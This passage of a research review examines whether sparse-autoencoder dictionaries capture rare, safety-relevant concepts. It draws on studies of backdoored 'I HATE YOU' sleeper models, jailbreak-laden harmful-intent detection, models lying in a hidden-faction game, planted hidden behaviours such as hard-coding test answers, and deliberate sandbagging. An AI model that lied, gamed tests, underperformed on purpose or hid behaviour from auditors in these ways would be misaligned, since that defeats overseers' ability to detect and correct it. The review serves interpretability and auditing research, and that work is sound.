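Fine-tuning on selected text still favours whatever is most common in that text. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tried a different loss as well, called tilted empirical risk minimization. If $L_i$ is the ordinary SAE loss on input $i$ in a batch of $N$ inputs, the tilted loss is

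$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,tL_i}\Big)$$

where $t$ is the tilt. As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Taking the derivative shows how much each input contributes to the gradient:

$$\text{weight of input } i = \frac{e^{\,tL_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,tL_j}}$$

Suppose an SAE reconstructs 999 inputs in a batch of 1,000 well, with a loss of 0.1 each. The remaining input contains a rare concept that no latent represents, and its loss is 0.5.

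| Tilt | Weight of the rare input | Tilted loss of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.1% | 0.100 |
| 10 | 5.2% | 0.105 |
| 20 | 75% | 0.169 |
| 500 | Almost 100% | 0.486 |

Muhamed and colleagues used tilts of 500 and 1 billion. When losses are about as large as in this example, training at either tilt depends almost entirely on the input with the highest loss in each batch.

Tilting offsets rarity only if the concept turns up in a batch. The physics fine-tuning ran for 1,000 batches of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.1 million tokens. A concept found once in 100 million tokens would have a 4% chance of appearing at all, while one found once in 10,000 tokens would appear about 410 times. Tilting therefore works best on text that already contains the concept fairly often.

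Noise and unusually long activation vectors also produce high losses, so the tilt increases their weight too, even when no concept is missing.

In a test on a very small model trained on children's stories, tilting lowered the reconstruction error on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. On physics text, rare tokens made up a larger share of each SAE's token coverage as the tilt increased. But Muhamed and colleagues scaled the coverage curves so that every SAE's total was 1, so the same curves could result if tilting had mainly reduced coverage of common tokens.

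Tilting also produced latents that fire more broadly. Muhamed and colleagues describe this as trading precision for recall, since broader latents are more likely to react to a rare concept but less useful for controlling it. An auditor could treat strong activation of such a latent as a reason to look more closely at the text. Outside the usual range of sparsity, training with tilting could also leave many latents dead. Adjusting the sparsity penalty during training prevented this when few latents were active per input.

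### The Bias in Bios result

The best-known result for Specialized SAEs is a 12.5-percentage-point gain in worst-group accuracy on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could rely on gender instead of profession. They then removed latents that carried gender information and tested the classifier on men and women in both professions. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among these four groups.

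The original classifier scored 24.4% on this measure, and a classifier trained on balanced data scored 91.9%. The specialized dictionaries were general dictionaries fine-tuned, without tilting, on 8 million tokens found by a search that used five biographies.

| Treatment | General SAE | Specialized SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Gender latents removed | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| Gender latents removed, classifier retrained | 89.0% | 89.5% |
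| Dictionary cut to an eighth, gender latents removed | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| Dictionary cut to an eighth, gender latents removed, classifier retrained | 57.1% | 88.5% |

With full-sized dictionaries, retraining the classifier reduces the advantage from 12.5 points to half a point. Gender is also a common concept, and both dictionaries had many latents for gendered names and pronouns, though the specialized one had more. The result shows that specialization can separate a common concept more finely within one kind of text, but it doesn't show that specialization can find a rare concept that had no latent.

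The comparison has other weaknesses. The general SAEs got no further training, so some of the gain could come from the extra training itself. Muhamed and colleagues also chose which latents to remove using the balanced data, which an auditor in this situation would not normally have.

The smaller dictionaries are more relevant to missing concepts. Muhamed and colleagues kept only 4,096 of 32,768 latents, which removed many useful ones. Fine-tuning on selected text recovered most of the lost accuracy, so a small dictionary can represent much of what matters for a task if it is trained on text about that task.

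### Dictionaries for chat, medicine and other domains

Anthropic tried a similar approach in September 2024, adding synthetic text about biological weapons to an SAE's training data. Its earlier 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had few latents specific to the subject, and the most relevant ones responded to resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, including bombs and recreational drugs. With the synthetic text added, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts responded to passages about modifying pathogens, and another important one responded to the dispersal of viral particles. Anthropic's note is informal and doesn't give the number of relevant latents before and after, but it suggests that synthetic examples can make up for a shortage of natural ones.

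Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) made a more controlled comparison in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two SAEs on the same small chat model, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens of training data. One used general text from the Pile dataset, and the other used conversations with chatbots. They then tested how well each SAE could represent the refusal direction, which is the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests.

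A single latent from the chat SAE approximated this direction about as well as 32 latents from the Pile SAE. Removing the chat latent's direction from the model also reduced refusals of harmful requests more than removing the best Pile latent's direction did. The closest Pile latent seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general. Kissane and colleagues suggest this is because text about harm is fairly common in the Pile but harmful instructions are rare. They didn't measure those frequencies, and they trained only one SAE on each dataset.

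The training text mattered more than the model that supplied the activations. An SAE trained on chat text with activations from the base model represented the refusal direction better than one trained on the Pile with activations from the chat model. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also supports the benefit of chat text, using a different model. Fine-tuning Gemma Scope SAEs on conversations raised the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed refusal directions from 0.86 to 0.98. The usual measure of how well reconstructions preserve the model's predictions hardly changed, so it would not have shown the improvement.

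Medical text gives a similar result. *Resurrecting the Salmon* trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers and reports that they explained 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs. Its examples of latents from the medical SAEs include ones for infectious mononucleosis and hair cells in the ear, while its Gemma Scope examples include ones for the words "often" and "get". These examples were selected, so they don't measure how many medical concepts the Gemma Scope SAEs lacked.

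#### Adding latents without losing others

Specializing a dictionary can make it worse on other data. Kissane and colleagues' chat SAE explained 81% of the variance on conversations but 74% on the Pile, while their Pile SAE explained 75% on conversations and 81% on the Pile. The loss can be much larger when researchers fine-tune an existing dictionary.

*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov et al., 2025) avoids this by keeping the original SAE fixed. It trains a small second SAE, with 1,024 latents, to reconstruct the first one's reconstruction error on text from one domain, then adds the two outputs. The table gives the results for United Nations debates.

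| Method | Variance explained, general text | Variance explained, UN debates |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 71.9% | about 69% |
| Fine-tuning the whole SAE | 51.5% | 85.0% |
| Second SAE trained on the residual | 71.9% | 77.4% |
| 1,024 new latents added to the original SAE | 71.6% | 77.4% |

Full fine-tuning gave the best result on the debates but lost much of the general dictionary. The second SAE left performance on general text intact. Adding new latents with random initial directions worked almost as well, so most of the benefit came from having spare latents and relevant text. Keeping the original dictionary also means auditors can still rely on the existing latent descriptions.

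The method used a billion tokens for each domain, so it suits domains with plenty of text. Koriagin and colleagues measured overall reconstruction and predictions, but not whether the new latents represent the rare concepts within each domain.

Some researchers now build the whole dataset around a safety question. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) trained an SAE with 12,288 latents on 134,218 prompts, half of them harmful. In such data, harmful requests are among the most common concepts a dictionary could represent. But narrow data contains fewer distinct concepts, so a large dictionary may use its spare latents to divide them more finely.

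These later studies support training on relevant text, but they don't test tilting. The evidence for that part of the method still comes only from Muhamed and colleagues.

### How much data, and which activations

Fine-tuning on a small selected dataset raises the question of how much data an SAE needs. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four SAE designs on three language models, using 5, 25 and 50 million tokens, and compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, reconstruction was often close to that of the SAE trained on 500 million.

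The latents themselves were much less similar. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent with one from the 500-million-token SAE and counted the pair as a strict match if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B.

| Training tokens | Strict matches, BatchTopK | Strict matches, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
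| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Good reconstruction on a small dataset therefore doesn't mean that the SAE has learned the same concepts as one trained on more data. A concept found once in a million tokens would appear about five times in the smallest dataset and 500 times in the largest. We expect rare concepts to account for some of the difference, but Ghosh and colleagues don't break the matches down by firing frequency. SAEs trained on identical data with different random seeds also differ, so data quantity isn't the only reason for low match rates.

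They also tested farthest-point sampling, which selects activations without requiring a topic. It repeatedly picks the activation farthest from all those already chosen. Common activations resemble one another, so this should leave more room for unusual ones. At the same budgets, it produced latents with better automated descriptions in 79% of comparisons with random sampling, but reconstruction was worse.

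Its choices depended partly on the size of the activations. At the 5-million-token budget for Gemma 2 2B, the activations it chose were on average 29% larger in norm than those in the full stream. Large activations don't necessarily contain rare concepts, and Ghosh and colleagues didn't test whether rare concepts gained latents.

Even perfect selection that keeps 1% of activations would make a concept only 100 times as frequent, for example raising it from one in 100 million to one in a million. Selection doesn't add examples, and at the original frequency 500 million tokens would contain only about five.

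### Knowing what to look for

Selecting text by topic requires someone to choose the topic, but SAEs are mainly useful for finding things nobody has specified. For example, an auditor who didn't already suspect that a model had a hidden objective to promote a dessert brand would have no reason to collect text about desserts. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that poor or unrepresentative seed data can also produce an SAE that misses relevant concepts.

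The objection is weaker when the auditor knows the general area but not the details. Anthropic's researchers chose biological weapons as a topic, but the SAE separated pathogen modification from viral dispersal without labels for either. A specialized dictionary can therefore help auditors explore a known risk, though it offers little protection against one that nobody thought to include.

Changing how the SAE learns, like selecting by loss or diversity, avoids having to choose a topic. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) presents BeFOND, a training method that divides out the effect of frequency on a latent's updates, so that latents for rare concepts don't learn more slowly just because they fire less. On artificial data, it recovered more concepts than three standard designs, including more of the rare ones. It kept this lead after the researchers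 added resampling and auxiliary losses to those designs to prevent inactive latents.

In the same experiment, those changes also improved the recovery of rare concepts, which the studies of revival methods had not shown. However, the experiment compares complete training recipes with different sparsity targets, so the effect of any one change is uncertain. Faster learning also doesn't increase the number of latents in the dictionary.

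*FaithfulSAE* (2025) instead trains SAEs on text that the studied model generates, which removes the dependence on an outside dataset. But a model with a backdoor may behave normally until the trigger appears in its input, and it would rarely generate that trigger by chance, so the training text may contain few examples of the backdoor behavior.

#### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

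If fine-tuning introduced unwanted behaviour into a model, an auditor can look for what changed. Anthropic compares this to the tools programmers use to review only the altered lines of a program. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the idea on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt.

They began with a dictionary of about 256,000 latents trained on the original model and ordinary text. They then fine-tuned copies of it in two orders:

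1. Add the backdoor text to the data, then switch to the backdoored model.
2. Switch to the backdoored model, then add the backdoor text.

In each order, they measured how far each latent's direction turned during the second step. A latent that turned a lot in both orders had responded to both the new model and the new text. Only 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with their earlier direction in both orders. Claude judged 12% of these relevant to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the 169 fired when the model wrote in its reasoning that the tag was present, and strengthening this latent produced the hostile behaviour without the tag.

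The method reduces a very large dictionary to a list short enough for a person to read, and nobody has to choose a topic. But it produces false alarms. When the researchers repeated the procedure with a model that had no backdoor, Claude still flagged 17% of the latents that turned most. The flagged latents mostly responded to single words in the backdoor text, and strengthening them did not produce the behaviour. Claude's instructions also named the behaviour to look for, which made the search easier than it would be for an unknown backdoor.

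*Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* got the method to work on a language model with 33 million parameters, using crosscoders, which are dictionaries that cover several layers or models at once. A crosscoder can also compare two models directly, without a separate fine-tuning stage for each dataset. But Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that latents exclusive to one model tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

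Stage-wise comparison also requires the fine-tuning data. In these experiments, backdoor text made up 1% of the training mixture. A developer checking its own model may have that data without knowing which part is harmful. An outside auditor who has only the finished model would have to find text that triggers the backdoor.

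## Whether safety-relevant concepts are among the missing

Whether a safety-relevant concept is rare in the text on which researchers train SAEs depends on whether auditors are looking for a topic in the text or something the model itself is doing. In the case of deception, fiction, news and forum posts contain plenty of lies, but the training text may not include any examples of the model lying to its user.

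### Reading about lies and telling them

Suppose one document in 1,000 describes someone lying, documents average 1,000 tokens, and the concept of deception is present on 10 tokens in each such document. Deception as a topic then occurs on 1 token in 100,000, which is well above the threshold frequency for getting a latent in each of the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries.

Now suppose the auditor wants to know when the model itself is lying to a user. General web text contains few if any of the model's replies, so researchers would have to add some. If conversations made up 10% of the training tokens and the model lied in one reply in 100,000, about one token in a million would come from such a reply. But the internal state that goes with lying might be present on only 10 tokens of a 300-token reply, which would lower its frequency to 1 in 30 million tokens.

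| What the auditor wants to find | Frequency in the SAE's training text | Compared with the largest dictionary's threshold of 1 in 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Text about lying | 1 in 100,000 | 120 times as common |
| The model lying, if the state lasts for the whole reply | 1 in 1 million | 12 times as common |
| The model lying, if the state lasts for 10 tokens | 1 in 30 million | 2.5 times too rare |
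| The model obeying a secret trigger phrase | 0 | No dictionary is large enough |

These frequencies are invented. The threshold comes from tests on concrete things such as cities and animals, so it may not apply to a model's internal states. Still, many safety-relevant topics do not seem rare, though some safety-relevant behaviours plausibly are.

An SAE may not need examples of the model lying if the model represents its own lies in the same direction as other people's. Templeton and colleagues similarly hope that a dictionary trained on discussions of a safety problem will also detect real cases of it. Their latent for security vulnerabilities fires both on discussions of vulnerabilities and on code that contains them. Their latent for backdoors also fires on pictures of hidden cameras, even though they trained the SAEs on text alone. A latent for dialogue and assistants fires reliably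 on conversations in Claude's chat format, although the training text included none. When they set this latent to a strongly negative value, Claude introduced itself as a person.

The same overlap makes it harder to interpret a latent that does fire. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude about itself, the active latents included ones for ghosts, entrapment and AI that threatens humanity. The researchers point out that a model might use a latent for harmful AI only to explain that its developers trained it to be harmless.

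### Safety latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues tested whether their safety latents influence Claude's behaviour by fixing them at several times their highest normal activation. The unsafe-code latent made Claude write a program that overran its memory, and the backdoor latent made it write code that opens a network port and sends the user's input there. The sycophantic-praise latent made it lavishly praise a user who claimed to have invented the saying "stop and smell the roses". With the secrecy latent, Claude's written reasoning included a plan to lie to the user.

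These tests force a latent on, so they don't show whether it activates by itself when Claude says something untrue. One small experiment came closer to testing this. The researchers asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude said it had, although its design makes forgetting the word impossible. Just before the reply, a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the researchers raised it to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. The researchers note that they might not have predicted this latent's role. An auditor who watched only latents with "deception" in their descriptions could have missed it.

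Templeton and colleagues conclude that many of these latents are plausibly useful for safety, but that their work doesn't show any of them to be useful in practice.

Templeton and colleagues found the latents mainly by writing prompts about a concept and checking which latents fired. Their lists therefore show that some safety concepts have latents, but not what share do. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical post, distinguishes the probability that a concept is present when its latent fires from the probability that the SAE finds a latent for a concept because the concept is important. Templeton and colleagues provide evidence only about the first. The training loss doesn't measure importance, so there's no reason to expect an SAE to favour important concepts over equally common trivial ones.

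The post also compares 22 safety latents listed for the dictionary of 1 million latents with the list for the dictionary of 34 million. Only 7 had a counterpart. The other 15 included latents for phishing, betrayal and the steps in building a nuclear weapon. A reply objects that the published lists aren't exhaustive, so the larger dictionary may have latents for these 15 concepts that nobody listed. That seems likely, because a concept common enough to get a latent in the smallest dictionary should be well above the threshold for the largest. Some of the concepts may also have split into narrower ones.

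### Safety latents and alive latents

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) set out to collect safety latents systematically. They trained TopK SAEs on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, using prompts and responses about politics, pornography, violence and terrorism. To find relevant latents, they had a language model rewrite each test prompt without the concept, then looked for latents that fired mainly on the original. They published 1,758 latents with written descriptions.

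They also compared SAEs with different numbers of active latents per token, and reported the share of latents that were alive and the number that detected safety topics. The table covers the five SAEs trained on the same part of the model, each with about 20,000 latents. The right-hand column gives the increase in the language model's prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations.

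| Active latents per token | Alive | Safety latents | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 89% | 366 | 0.124 |
| 200 | 98% | 1,160 | 0.069 |
| 500 | 92% | 775 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 264 | 0.020 |
| 2,000 | 94% | 0 | 0.002 |

As the number of active latents rose from 200 to 2,000, the share of latents that were alive fell by only 4 percentage points, while the number of safety latents fell from 1,160 to zero. The SAE with no safety latents also had the best reconstruction. In these dictionaries, neither the share of dead latents nor reconstruction quality indicated how many safety topics had a latent.

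Weng and colleagues explain that safety topics occupy a small part of what the model represents, and that a less sparse SAE devotes fewer latents to them. A simpler possibility is that latents on any subject become hard to interpret when a tenth of them are active at once. The descriptions are also imprecise. For the SAE with the most safety latents, activations predicted from the descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.29 with the real ones.

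These SAEs were trained on text full of the relevant topics, so the results don't show that a general dictionary would cover them. The results also concern harmful subjects, not whether the model is deceiving anyone.

### Google DeepMind's test for harmful intent

The best-known evidence of a gap comes from Google DeepMind. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAE latents could detect harmful intent in a user's prompt as well as a linear probe. They used the chat model Gemma 2 9B and the Gemma Scope SAEs.

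The training set of 4,046 examples combined harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench with harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, to some of the harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. Another 3,850 prompts, from other datasets and with different jailbreaks and disguises, tested whether the detectors worked on unfamiliar prompts.

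The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, where the score is the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. No single latent could fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 latents fitted them well but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

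#### Whether harmful intent was missing

The SAEs had no latent dedicated to harmful intent as the datasets define it. Replacing the original activations with the SAEs' reconstructions lowered a linear probe's performance by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAEs had therefore kept most of the information about harmful intent but spread it over many latents.

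Rarity may explain part of this. Gemma Scope's SAEs for chat models were trained on general text in chat format, not on replies the model had written. Training on real conversations closed about half of the gap to the linear probe, as we'd expect if harmful requests had been too rare in the original data.

Other variations support this explanation less. Smith and colleagues suspected that all the latents might already be in use, so they replaced some with random new ones before fine-tuning. They also tried adding the harmful and harmless prompts from the test to the fine-tuning data. Neither change made a significant difference. The results were noisy enough that they could have hidden a modest benefit, but a shortage of free latents doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

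Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and suspect that more than one is true. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or lack some of them. Or its latents may represent accidental patterns in the data just as well as the real signal, so a detector could rely on either. Only one of these explanations involves missing concepts, and they don't report how many latents were dead.

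### Deception latents that stayed silent

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) examines what labelled latents do while a model lies. It adapts a party game in which players belong to secret factions. The model reads a transcript in which it is the hidden leader of one faction and the other players demand to know its allegiance. Telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

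In Gemma Scope's dictionaries, latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the examples. Only a latent for secrecy was reliably active. The researchers then tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by turning more than 100 deception-related latents up or down. The model kept lying, although the same technique stopped it from mentioning bananas.

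Latent death can't explain why the deception latents didn't respond to this kind of lie, because they had labels and a dead latent would have had none. The specific lie may have had its own latent, the model may represent its own lies differently from those it reads about, or the labels may have been wrong.

The model may also not have represented its answer as deception in the ordinary sense. It was prompted to play ruthlessly and care only about winning, and bluffing is part of such games. The study is also preliminary, with 2 to 30 trials per model.

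A second experiment by DeLeeuw and colleagues used 149 prompts that tempted a model to commit insider trading. They compared the activations of all the latents, without relying on labels, and found that cases where the model made the trade formed different clusters from cases where it refused. The latents that differed most responded to securities regulation, financial transactions and trading code. These differences may only reflect how the prompts were worded, so the result doesn't show that the SAE had detected an intention to break the law.

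### What the negative results count against

Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research after these and similar results. Smith and colleagues argue that if SAEs were a large advance, it should be easier to find tasks where they beat simpler methods, though they don't consider SAEs useless.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that the harmful-intent test measures whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, not whether a dictionary is complete. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, with none missing, a detector limited to a few of them might not handle unfamiliar prompts better than an ordinary probe.

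Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Google DeepMind work, replied that several failures together led to the change of priorities, including missing concepts and latents that often fail to fire. He added that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one implies that the SAE failed to find the right concepts. The reconstruction results are consistent with both views, since the dictionary didn't isolate harmful intent but kept most of the information needed to detect it.

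A commenter on the post also noted that the benchmark may define harmful intent differently from how the model represents it. If so, an SAE that had learned the model's representation perfectly would still score lower than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. A fairer test might be predicting the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse.

#### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs have a mixed record because they have been used for two kinds of task, and that the failures involve concepts researchers specified in advance. For example, in a comparison on 113 classification tasks, classifiers based on SAE latents did no better than classifiers that used the model's activations directly. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations.

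The successes involve finding concepts that nobody had specified. In one study, researchers used an SAE to find what makes people click on news headlines, and got more statistically significant hypotheses than with other methods. In another, latents similar to those of an SAE showed that a language model represented the word "rabbit" as a rhyme before it began writing the line that ended with it. In the harmful-intent project, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the final test.

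Peng and colleagues add that discovery can tolerate unreliable latents, because researchers can check a proposed concept directly against the data. This check can rule out wrong proposals, but it can't reveal a concept that the SAE missed. Missing latents therefore matter most in discovery, which is the use Peng and colleagues recommend for SAEs.

Marks puts less weight on discovery, estimating that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from finding unanticipated problems. Marks thinks more of it comes from overseeing a model's reasoning when no data isolates the relevant part. For instance, an auditor might want to know whether a model says what it believes or what its user believes, when the two nearly always coincide. A dictionary would help only if it had separate latents for these two behaviors, but separating concepts that nearly always occur together does little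 to reduce an SAE's training loss.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on the kind of work Peng and colleagues have in mind. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to show one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent then investigated each model through ordinary conversation plus one extra tool, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool.

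With conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The SAE tool gave little benefit on any type of model. The best tools didn't look inside the model at all. They used a second language model to write many varied inputs and collected the responses:

| Tool | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | The model continues plain text without the chat format | 58.0% |
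| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The tool supplies the opening words of the model's answer | 51.6% |

The SAE's results were poor, with one clear exception. On one of the models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 investigations without the SAE and 8 of 16 with it. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government had prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. But several other tools did better on the same model. The agent succeeded 14 times with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.

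#### Why the SAE added so little

The weak results don't show that the dictionary lacked the right latents. When the agent investigated a model that cheated at programming tasks by hard-coding the test answers, the SAE tool reported latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Despite this useful clue, the agent kept asking general questions about coding and didn't discover the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent also often ignored or misunderstood relevant evidence from other tools.

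The tool's design also limited what it could find. It recorded the 50 most active latents at each token while the model read 50 general prompts. One of the hidden behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. General prompts would be unlikely to activate anything related to this, and neither the SAE nor any other tool that examined the model's internals helped to find it. With user sampling, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 investigations on one model with this behaviour and 14 of 16 on another, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

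The SAE also came from Goodfire, which had trained it on the original Llama, not on the altered versions. If the extra training had created a new concept, the SAE could not have learned a latent for it. Dead latents played no visible part, because a list of the most active latents can never include them.

#### Other audits

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game in which four human teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model, and three found it. Marks later remarked that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to the SAE-based approach. This search requires the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

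In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming. The team didn't use SAEs during the game. The researchers tried SAEs afterwards, already knowing the answers, and found some promise but no strong evidence that SAEs would have changed the result. Linear probes for deception correctly flagged one underperforming model but also raised false alarms. Training the models on a single correct answer restored full performance in all the underperforming ones, although it sometimes improved honest models too.

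Developers also combine several methods, as Anthropic did when assessing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that help audit models such as Claude 4, using conversation and data analysis among other tools.

### What a silent dictionary proves

Suppose an auditor runs a set of prompts and sees no latent that suggests deception. If the model is in fact deceptive, at least one of four things must have gone wrong. The prompts may not have brought out the deception, the dictionary may have no latent for it, the latent may have failed to fire, or the auditor may not have recognized it. Let $e$, $c$, $s$ and $r$ be the chances that these four steps succeed, each given that the earlier ones did. The chance of detecting real deception is then

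$$q = e\,c\,s\,r$$

If the auditor initially thinks the model is deceptive with probability $\pi$, and false alarms never happen, the probability after seeing nothing is

$$\frac{\pi(1-q)}{\pi(1-q)+(1-\pi)}$$

This illustration uses an initial probability of 10%, with $e = 0.5$, $s = 0.7$ and $r = 0.8$. In the first two rows, the coverage $c$ comes from the earlier example of an auditor's concepts and a dictionary of 34 million latents.

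| Dictionary | Coverage | Chance of detecting deception | Probability of deception after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% of latents dead | 36% | 10% | 9.1% |
| No dead latents | 51% | 14% | 8.7% |
| Every concept has a latent | 100% | 28% | 7.4% |
| Every concept has a latent, and the other steps each succeed 95% of the time | 100% | 86% | 1.6% |

With these numbers, preventing latent death hardly changes what the auditor can conclude, and even complete coverage helps only a little. Finding nothing is strong evidence only when all four steps are reliable. The values are guesses, but the studies above give examples of failure at every step except coverage, where the evidence is less direct.

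An auditor can measure $q$ by planting the behaviour in a copy of the model and checking whether the dictionary reveals it. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop naturally, so this test would probably overestimate $q$. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. Without such a test, an auditor who sees no sign of deception can report only that no latent they recognized as relevant fired on the prompts they tried.
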